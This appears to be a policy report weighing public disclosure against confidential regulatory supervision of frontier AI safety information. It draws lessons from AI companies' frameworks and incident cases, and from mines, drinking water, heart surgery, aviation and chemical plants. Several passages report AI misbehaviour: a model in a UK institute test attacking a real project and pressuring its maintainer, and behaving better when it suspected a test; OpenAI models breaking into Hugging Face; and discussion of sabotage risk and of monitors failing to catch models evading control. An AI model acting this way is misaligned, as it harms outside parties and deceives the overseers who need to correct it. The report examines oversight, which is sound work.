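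In November, three groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two MEPs and several researchers joined them, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model scored in a test. They also want the Commission to be ready to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

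Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who co-chairs the working group with McNamara, made a similar demand in September. He wants the Office to get access to models, run independent evaluations and require companies to reduce risks, rather than rely on "corporate self-reporting".

The Commission already has the legal power to do most of this, but it may lack the people and equipment. Repeating a company's test requires access to the model, computing power and staff who know how to draw out abilities the model doesn't readily show. Checking a claim about training compute might mean examining records from data centres outside Europe.

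Publication wouldn't replace this kind of inspection. A researcher can notice that a published figure looks wrong, but only someone with access to the company's records can show that it is false. The letter is mainly an argument for a stronger regulator, and people on both sides of the debate about secrecy could sign it.

The Office shares some of what it knows with people outside government. At a meeting on 16 November, it updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement and presented an overview of recent incidents and of how companies are automating AI research. One of the Forum's two chairs works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaign group. Members can ask awkward questions, but the Forum only advises, and nothing in Uuk's account suggests that its members saw the companies' reports.

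### What the American and British governments have published

The United States differs in speed and openness. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

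So a government can act within days on evidence the public hasn't seen. This answers the criticism that officials under confidential supervision will do nothing with secret information. But it strengthens the criticism that outsiders cannot judge the government's decisions, in this case whether it had good grounds for withdrawing the models or for allowing them back. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release details of the framework. The pages that Protect Democracy obtained by suing reveal only part of it.

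If the tests and standards are secret, a company in Anthropic's position also can't easily show its customers that the order was a mistake, and its competitors can't learn how to avoid a similar order.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, publicly disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own. During a test it ran in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, says that no harm resulted.

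The institute also replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they suspected a test. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

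Researchers can use these findings, which suggest, for instance, that asking a model whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. The institute published them with a general account of the event, which let the public see that a government body had made a mistake with its own test settings.

The comparison with the AI Office is imperfect because the institute was writing about its own test, whereas the Office would be writing about a company's confidential report, perhaps during an investigation that could end in a fine. The institute also has no power to punish Anthropic, which may have made the company more relaxed about publication, and the account appeared three months after the event. Still, the British case shows that a government can explain an incident usefully without giving attackers instructions, at least once the immediate danger has passed.

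### Incidents the public never hears about

Confidential supervision that works well may leave no public evidence. Suppose the AI Office reads Alder's report on a near miss, asks for a stronger safeguard and gets it within a week. No journalist writes about this because no harm occurred. The four sets of incidents in 2026 became public because companies announced them or outsiders exposed them, so they may not be representative of the rest.

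Publicly known incidents are weak evidence of how often companies fail to report. Suppose 20 incidents occurred in a year. Companies reported 18 to the Office and publicly announced two of those, and researchers exposed the two that companies had not reported. The public would know of four incidents, half of them unreported to the Office, although only 10% of all incidents went unreported.

Now suppose that companies reported only two of the 20 incidents to the Office and announced both publicly, and that researchers exposed two of the other 18. The public would know of the same four incidents, and half of them would again be unreported, but this time companies would have hidden 90% of all the incidents from the Office.

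The public record establishes that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks without telling the public, that outsiders exposed two of the incidents, and that by late November the Commission was still collecting basic facts about how many there had been. It can't establish whether the Office has quietly prevented harm, whether OpenAI reported the wiki before the press forced it to, or how many events companies have kept from everyone.

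The Commission could answer some of these questions without releasing any reports. It now has the companies' own counts of incidents and knows the date on which each formal report arrived. Publishing those totals and dates would not help an attacker defeat a safeguard, and it would reveal very little to competitors. The Commission might reasonably withhold a figure that could prejudice an investigation, but only until the investigation ends. The totals would still exclude incidents that companies failed to notice or chose to hide, so the Office would also need its own inspections and tip-offs to estimate how many go unreported.

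## What AI companies' published safety documents tell outsiders

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and reports on particular models even when nothing has gone wrong. Requiring companies to publish these documents is worthwhile only if outsiders can use them to judge a company's work or catch its mistakes. Researchers have scored the documents against long lists of criteria, and campaigners, journalists and evaluators have used them to challenge individual companies.

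### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies tell the public about their general-purpose models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. One indicator, for example, requires a company to disclose the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk tests. The researchers asked companies to send reports on their practices, and collected the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

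The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the method changed in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2024, companies could reveal new information in reports they wrote for the Index, which explains much of the rise. In 2025, the researchers revised the indicators, and Stanford HAI mentions this change when it reports the fall. So the lower average doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, although some did. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

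The total score is only a rough guide to safety information, because a company can also gain points by reporting its water use or how it pays data workers. The findings on risk tests are more relevant. Companies usually publish some results, but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its model's capability tests. This overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions may score highly more from memory than from ability.

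### How much the safety frameworks promise

The scores for information sharing in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* are part of a wider assessment. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

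| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best of its peers on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on promises to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because they used terms like "severe" that can't be measured. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they planned to do rather than safeguards they would use. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

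These scores measure what the companies have written, not what they do. SaferAI graded them against a standard it had helped develop, and AI risk management is a much younger field than nuclear safety. But the last column shows that companies could promise three times as much as the median company does just by copying each other's commitments.

For outsiders, the biggest problem with these documents is their vague wording. When a company says it "may consider" pausing development, nobody can later show that it broke a commitment. The vagueness matters more now that California can penalise a company for not following its own safety framework.

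### Changes that companies don't point out

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of the same 12 companies' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Companies had published some account of what changed for eight of these revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to things like a commitment's scope, strength or the threshold that triggers it.

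The companies' accounts omitted 30% of the changes entirely. They mentioned the general area of another 34%, but a reader couldn't tell which commitment had changed or how. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

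Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes. Companies did not identify 70% of weakenings in their accounts of the revisions, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Zhu used Claude models to help classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. But their overall rates on that sample were only three to six percentage points lower than Zhu's.

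Zhu could find these changes only because the companies had published both versions. But few readers will compare two long documents line by line, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it didn't publish one for the largest revision, which contained 86 material changes.

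### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project compared the card with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It concluded that a High rating required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which took effect in January.

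OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

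The two documents were detailed enough for a small group to make a specific allegation within days, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public. But the documents weren't clear enough to settle the dispute. Outsiders also couldn't check what OpenAI's experts had concluded about the model's independence, though an official with power to demand the records could.

Outsiders used the same framework again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level above High, and asked whether the company disputed this. The framework requires certain safeguards before OpenAI can continue developing such a model. OpenAI later named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, but that doesn't settle whether the model in the July incident had already reached that level. Outsiders could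 apply the public definition only by guessing the model's abilities from accounts of the break-in.

Public information can still lead to official action. In August, state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that, based on "facts already in the public record", OpenAI may have broken the law. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the hack. But some of the facts in the letter came from people familiar with OpenAI's practices, not from documents the company had to publish.

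### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety tests, according to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, when anyone could already use the model for free, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company hadn't published a model card because it considered the release experimental.

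Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) a week later and promised more detailed reports. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the six-page card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

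In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They had no legal deadline to enforce, but under SB 53, a large developer that reported on a new frontier model three weeks after releasing it would now risk a penalty. The law would do less about a model card that was published on time but contained little information.

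### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are especially useful because METR saw material the public did not and could judge how much it mattered.

In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The public version had five redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that publishing those passages would have had some disadvantage for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk, although some information from one of them could safely have been published. METR also said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several weaknesses in the report's arguments, including the possibility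 that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions seem to have been more useful than the redacted passages. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for ones that rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then rated its concern about the scan as less serious. Someone reading only the public report would not have known about the failure or the manual check.

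METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the probability at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

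Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 people it asked believed the model met the threshold. The public system card disclosed that five of them had initially answered differently. Anthropic had then contacted those five to discuss their replies. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR learned this privately from Anthropic and expected the company to correct the report.

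METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed with that conclusion, partly because METR's own tests showed that the model couldn't do this kind of research (METR, 2026). A careful member of the public could have noticed that 16 people is a small sample, and perhaps that five of them had first answered differently. Only someone with access to private information could have found the missing answer.

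These reviews support a tiered arrangement, because METR could check the confidential material and publish its criticisms without revealing secrets. They also show that the arrangement depends heavily on the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the research report, though it didn't remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact material but not block publication. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

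### OpenAI's public summary for the EU

OpenAI has published the summary of its safety framework that Measure 10.2 of the EU Code provides for. The company describes this 20-page document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as both its public summary under the Code and its framework under California's law.

In its published document, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. At the top tier for loss of control, monitoring can't reliably detect whether a model is evading human control. OpenAI admits that its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. It doesn't say when it expects its models to reach the next tier, though the Code requires that estimate in the full framework.

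The table compares this summary with a full Model Report.

| Subject | Full Model Report under the Code | OpenAI's public summary of its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results that help explain the risks, with methods and at least five random samples from each relevant test | A general account of how OpenAI tests models, with no results |
| Why the risk is acceptable | A detailed justification for the model, and conditions in which it would fail | A statement that OpenAI writes such a justification |
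| Safeguards | Each safeguard and its limitations | General types, such as monitoring after release |
| Security | Which attackers the company should be able to stop | Types of protection, such as encryption and approval by several people |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports, or reasons why no independent evaluator tested the model | A statement that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input |
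| Plans | A six-month outlook | Nothing about particular future models |

Much of the difference arises because a framework describes a company's procedures, while a Model Report describes one model. The public has to rely on OpenAI's system cards for results on a particular model. OpenAI says it publishes details of its risk assessments there or in other reports when it launches a model, but the company decides how much detail to include.

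Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers can't check whether the list is accurate.

### Why the documents are thin

One explanation is that publication makes companies cautious about what they write. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives them a new reason for caution, because OpenAI was accused of breaking the law over a safeguard it had promised voluntarily.

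OpenAI splits its promises between two documents, which fits this explanation. It says its Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. If only the first counts as the company's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could make ambitious promises in the second with less legal risk. But companies might have good reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI points out that its two define risk differently.

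The other explanation is that the law requires too little, since SB 53 accepts very short summaries and Measure 10.2 requires them only under certain conditions. When the Transparency Index asked specific questions in 2024, companies published new information on an average of almost 17 indicators each, though no law required it. This suggests they leave out many things because nobody asks for them. The wide range of scores in 2025 also shows that companies can choose how much to disclose, although IBM probably has fewer dangerous capabilities to describe than OpenAI.

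OpenAI lobbied against California's law in 2025 but has since said that it should go further. The company probably doesn't find the present rules very demanding if it is asking for stricter ones. It may also have other motives, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could hold back OpenAI's competitors.

The timing gives little support to the idea that legal liability led companies to weaken their commitments. SaferAI found the frameworks vague before SB 53 took effect, though companies could already expect such laws. In Zhu's data, 78% of the changes in revisions before January 2026 weakened commitments, compared with 72% afterwards. But Zhu had only a handful of revisions in each period and draws no conclusion about cause.

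Another reason, METR's reviews suggest, is that the work behind a document can itself be thin. A survey of 16 people is weak evidence whether the company publishes it, writes a longer public summary of it or sends it only to a regulator.

The AI Office is best placed to find out which explanation is right, because it can compare each full Model Report with what the company published about the same model. Suppose Alder's confidential report on Heron contains ten pages of hacking results and the public summary has two sentences. Then Alder had the results and chose not to publish them, either out of caution or because the law let it say very little. If the confidential report is also vague, the Office should ask for better tests, because publication isn't the main problem.

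Researchers would need to see how companies respond to stricter rules to tell whether they disclose little out of caution or because the law requires little. New York may adopt minimum standards for frameworks by 2028. If companies then publish specific thresholds and test results, the old law required too little. If they meet the standards by making weaker promises, or stop publishing information they used to disclose voluntarily, caution is the better explanation. The comparison will work only if researchers score documents from before and after the change on the same criteria, and the Transparency Index changed its criteria in 2025.

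## What other industries show about publishing safety information

Researchers can't yet measure how AI companies respond to stricter publication rules, but other industries have had such rules for decades. Evidence from mines, water suppliers and hospitals shows whether organisations behave differently once the public can see their safety records. Evidence from aviation, chemical plants and medicines shows what happened where people feared that publication would discourage candour, weaken security or reveal trade secrets.

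The main studies of mines, water and surgery compare, over the same period, a group that newly had to publish safety information with a similar group that did not. If violations fall by 30% in the first group and by 10% in the second, researchers attribute only the difference of 20 percentage points to the duty to publish, since something else must have caused the fall that both groups share.

### Mine records that were already public

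In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance, that requires companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, most of these companies must also announce the finding to investors within four business days.

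The mine-safety agency had already been posting its inspection results online since 2000, usually within a day. But few people visited the site, and it was often hard to tell which mines belonged to which parent company.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore measure the effect of distributing already public information more widely. It compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to report this way with about 23,500 whose owners didn't, using data from 2002 to 2013. In the first group, citations for breaking safety rules per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the second. In a smaller sample that excluded the smallest mines, injuries that killed a miner, caused permanent disability or kept someone off work for at least a week fell by 13%.

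Citations probably didn't fall just because inspectors had become more lenient, knowing that a serious citation would now reach investors. Minor citations, which companies don't have to report, fell too, and serious injuries are hard to hide. Christensen and colleagues also found no sign that listed companies had sold their most dangerous mines to private owners.

Coal mines covered by the rule produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work than they otherwise would have. The researchers estimated that labour costs were about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so the lost productivity cost about 0.9% of revenue (0.071 × 0.125).

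It is less clear why the rule worked, but Christensen and colleagues think investors were part of the reason. A company's share price fell by 0.41% on average in the two days after it announced an imminent danger order, and by about 2% after its first such announcement. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when these orders appeared only on the agency's website. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change*, mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much when the company itself announced the order.

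The evidence on share prices is fairly weak, though. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen, 2020) found no market reaction to coal companies' regular safety disclosures, and no evidence of a negative reaction in most cases where a single miner died. This doesn't directly contradict Christensen and colleagues, who looked at urgent announcements, while Olsen looked at periodic ones. But if investors mostly ignore the periodic reports, something else must explain much of the improvement. It may be that senior managers now have to sign off the safety record every quarter and can't easily say they didn't know about it.

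A House committee approved a bill to repeal the rule in November 2017 (National Law Review, *House Finance Committee Approves Legislation to Repeal Dodd-Frank Act Mine Safety Disclosure*, 2017), but the bill never became law.

### Water reports for customers

Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to tell customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide a report on request, and those with up to 9,999 can publish it in a local newspaper. Larger suppliers originally had to mail a copy to every customer, and the largest also had to put it online.

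These size limits let researchers compare suppliers with different duties. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that larger suppliers that had to post their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, they also found that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

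One state might be unusual, so Bennear and Olmstead later worked with Jonathan Baker on a national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (2022), which used data on 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. They paired systems above each size limit with similar ones below it. Before the rule, systems that had to publish averaged about 0.127 health violations a year. Afterwards, in the raw figures, they had 0.039 fewer a year than the trend in their matches would predict, a fall of about 31%. In the full analysis, the effect was around 33%, and it lasted for at least the four years of data after the rule.

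The national results differ from the Massachusetts ones in that most of the improvement came from having to publish at all. Posting reports or putting them online may have reduced violations further, but the evidence for this was weaker.

This is the closest of the six cases to the dispute over AI, because the suppliers had been reporting violations to the authorities for many years before 1998. The new rule extended that reporting to the public, and violations fell.

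But customers probably didn't force the change. Almost every supplier is a local monopoly, and Baker and colleagues estimate that household water use would drop by only about 3% even if customers drank only bottled water. Suppliers in rich areas responded no more than those in poor areas, and local politics made no difference. The researchers think suppliers most likely improved their own procedures, though they had no data to test this. If they are right, a safety report can be useful even when hardly anyone reads it, as long as its writers expect that someone might.

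Some of the improvement may only reflect incomplete records. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to the federal database, but only about 16% of failures to monitor the water. Random gaps would only make the effect harder to detect, but the results would be biased if suppliers subject to the new rule also became less likely to appear in the data.

Suppliers can also avoid violations by taking extra samples. Earlier research by Bennear and others found that some Massachusetts suppliers did this. At the time, a large system broke the rule on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 40 would be over the limit, at 7.5%. If it took another 21 samples and all were clean, the rate would fall to 4.9%, although the water was no better. Collecting the paper records needed to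 detect this took a year for Massachusetts alone, so Baker and colleagues couldn't repeat the check nationally.

The researchers also found no evidence that suppliers reduced the violations customers fear most by increasing another kind. Suppliers could have done this by adding extra disinfectant, which kills microbes but leaves behind chemicals that may cause cancer.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

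New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors often know things about a patient that official records don't capture.

A surgeon can improve his published death rate by turning away sicker patients, even if more people die as a result. Suppose he has 80 fairly healthy patients, 1% of whom will die after surgery, and 20 sicker ones, 10% of whom will die. If he operates on all 100, he can expect 2.8 deaths, or 2.8%. If he turns away 15 of the sicker patients, he can expect 1.3 deaths among the remaining 85, or about 1.5%. But if 20% of the patients he turned away die without surgery, that adds 3 deaths, for a total of 4.3.

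Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found a milder version of this in *Is More Information Better*. They used records from 1987 to 1994 of older patients covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. As well as people who had surgery, they followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, because a hospital can't choose who has a heart attack. They judged how ill patients were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

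After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% healthier than before, relative to other states. Heart attack patients in general showed no such change. Only the healthier heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of second heart attacks rose by 0.5 points, from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths in this group, but the other didn't.

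The death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, so the policy looks like a success if you count only those patients, as some earlier studies did.

The report cards did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues treated teaching status as a rough sign of quality. They concluded that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least at first, but warned that their data covered at most the first four years and that the long-term benefits might be large.

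Later research is mixed. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's hospitals had a reason to improve their figures but patients couldn't yet see them. The death rate among bypass patients fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Chen and Meinecke took this as evidence that hospitals had neither improved nor started choosing healthier patients. The study weakens the case that Pennsylvania's surgeons gamed the figures, but it doesn't refute the findings for New York, because it covers only one state before patients could see the results.

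*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass, for which results are published, than an equally risky operation for which they are not. The review describes risk aversion as the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting, though it also finds modest improvements in some results. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects, but that the studies differ too much for firm conclusions.

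New York later showed that officials can repair a badly designed measure. The state also published results for a procedure that reopens blocked arteries without open surgery. Doctors seemed reluctant to perform it on heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood and many patients die even with treatment. In 2006, New York stopped counting these patients in its published figures. According to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016), they then became 28% more likely to have the procedure, compared with 9% in the comparison states. Their risk of dying in hospital also fell faster. The analysis covered 45,977 patients, a quarter of them in New York, according to NEJM Journal Watch. But New York's doctors still used the procedure less than doctors elsewhere, so the change solved only part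 of the problem.

Report cards may have some of their benefit even if they aren't published. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to the report cards' effect on their profits. A regulator that received confidential reports from several AI companies could privately tell each one how its safeguards compare with the others'.

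### Who controls the measurement

The three cases had different results largely because the organisations had different opportunities to change their scores without becoming safer.

| | Who produces the figures | What the organisation can choose | What happened after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Government inspectors, who visit at least two or four times a year | Very little, though it can argue with the inspector | Fewer citations and fewer serious injuries |
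| Drinking water | The supplier, which tests against legal limits | When to test, and how many extra samples to take | Fewer recorded violations, some possibly avoided by sampling |
| Heart surgery | The hospital, with adjustments by the state | Which patients to operate on | Fewer deaths among bypass patients, but worse results for sicker heart attack patients |

AI companies have at least as much choice as the surgeons did. Alder can decide which dangerous abilities to test in Heron, how hard its testers try to draw them out, and what score counts as worrying. If a new law required it to publish the results in a league table, Alder could improve its position by choosing easier tests or by training Heron on questions similar to those in the tests.

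This suggests that a published score is much more useful when an outside tester chooses the test, or when the company has to report how it chose. It doesn't mean that publication would make AI companies behave worse. The New York change also suggests that officials should look for cases that disappear from the figures, which for AI would be models and tests rather than patients.

### Pilots who report to NASA

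People usually cite aviation to argue that people admit more in confidence. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021). A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier. Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, told AOPA, an American pilots' association, that the airline had reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA said it "didn't know what to do with the information".

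In 1975, the FAA set up a programme to collect such warnings. It received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive them because it also punished pilots. In 1976, the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run a new system, which the FAA would pay for.

The NASA system divides information in three ways:

- **NASA** receives the full report, with the person's name, so that its analysts can call back with questions. It then removes the name and other identifying details.
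- **The FAA** gets warnings and studies without learning who sent the reports.
- **The public** can read the anonymous accounts, along with a newsletter and research based on them.

Pilots also get some protection from punishment. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided it hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions.

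NASA says it has received more than two million reports, a striking contrast with 1975. But the new system changed both who received the reports and whether pilots could avoid punishment, so the contrast doesn't show which mattered more to them. There is also no comparison group that could show how many crashes the system has prevented.

The system has weaknesses too. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. Some pilots may file mainly to avoid a penalty. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the government asked pilots in 2025 for feedback on how well the system works.

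This case supports keeping the identity of the person who admits a mistake confidential, but not the mistake itself, which NASA publishes. It also suggests that a regulator can discourage candour, as publicity can. The Commission can fine the companies that send incident reports to its AI Office, so the EU's arrangement is closer to the FAA's 1975 programme than to NASA's. But the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, whereas pilots could stay silent. NASA's model would therefore suit near misses better than serious incidents, since AI companies usually have no legal duty to report near misses.

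An AI version of NASA's reporting system for pilots would probably collect reports from engineers rather than companies, because engineers' position is closer to that of pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but if an engineer described how an unreleased model had escaped from a particular type of sandbox, the company could probably guess who wrote the report.

### Chemical accident scenarios in reading rooms

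US rules for chemical plants are an example of how lawmakers responded when safety information looked useful to terrorists. Under a programme that began in the 1990s, plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan for managing accident risks. The plan includes a worst-case estimate of how far a poisonous cloud could travel beyond the site and how many people live within that distance.

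The EPA had intended to put the plans online. Security officials objected that anyone in the world could then search for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. Environmental groups replied that neighbours needed the information and that publicity would push companies to use safer chemicals.

Congress passed a compromise in August 1999. According to EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security, and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, the law restricted access to the accident scenarios, the database built from them, and any state or national ranking of plants based on them, but the rest of each plan remained available. The government had a year to study the risks and write permanent rules, which the EPA and the Justice Department published on 4 August 2000.

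Under those rules, people can go to federal reading rooms and see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, as well as for plants near where they live or work. They have to show identification, and they can take notes but not make copies. The rules also provided for an online tool that shows whether an address might be in danger, without naming the plant. Local emergency planners can get the full scenarios, and the 1999 law required most plants to hold a public meeting to explain their scenarios.

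This is a form of tiered disclosure in which the public can see almost everything but can collect it only slowly. The restriction hinders an attacker looking for the worst target, who would want thousands of scenarios, more than a worried resident, who needs one or two.

Keeping part of the plans in reading rooms makes that information harder to use. A person who works full-time and lives far from a reading room may never go, and researchers can't easily compare plants across the country. Critics also argued that secrecy did not remove the chemicals, and that an attacker can often find a large tank by looking. After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA took the rest of the plans off its website, which shows how a narrow restriction can grow after a shock.

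Nobody can say with confidence whether the restriction prevented an attack. Such attacks were already very rare, so their absence afterwards proves little.

For AI, the approach would suit information that becomes dangerous mainly when someone collects a lot of it, such as a list of which hospitals, power companies and banks rely on a model with a known weakness. It would do little to keep secret a prompt that defeats Heron's biology safeguards, because a single visitor could memorise the prompt and post it online that evening.

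### Clinical trial reports in the EU

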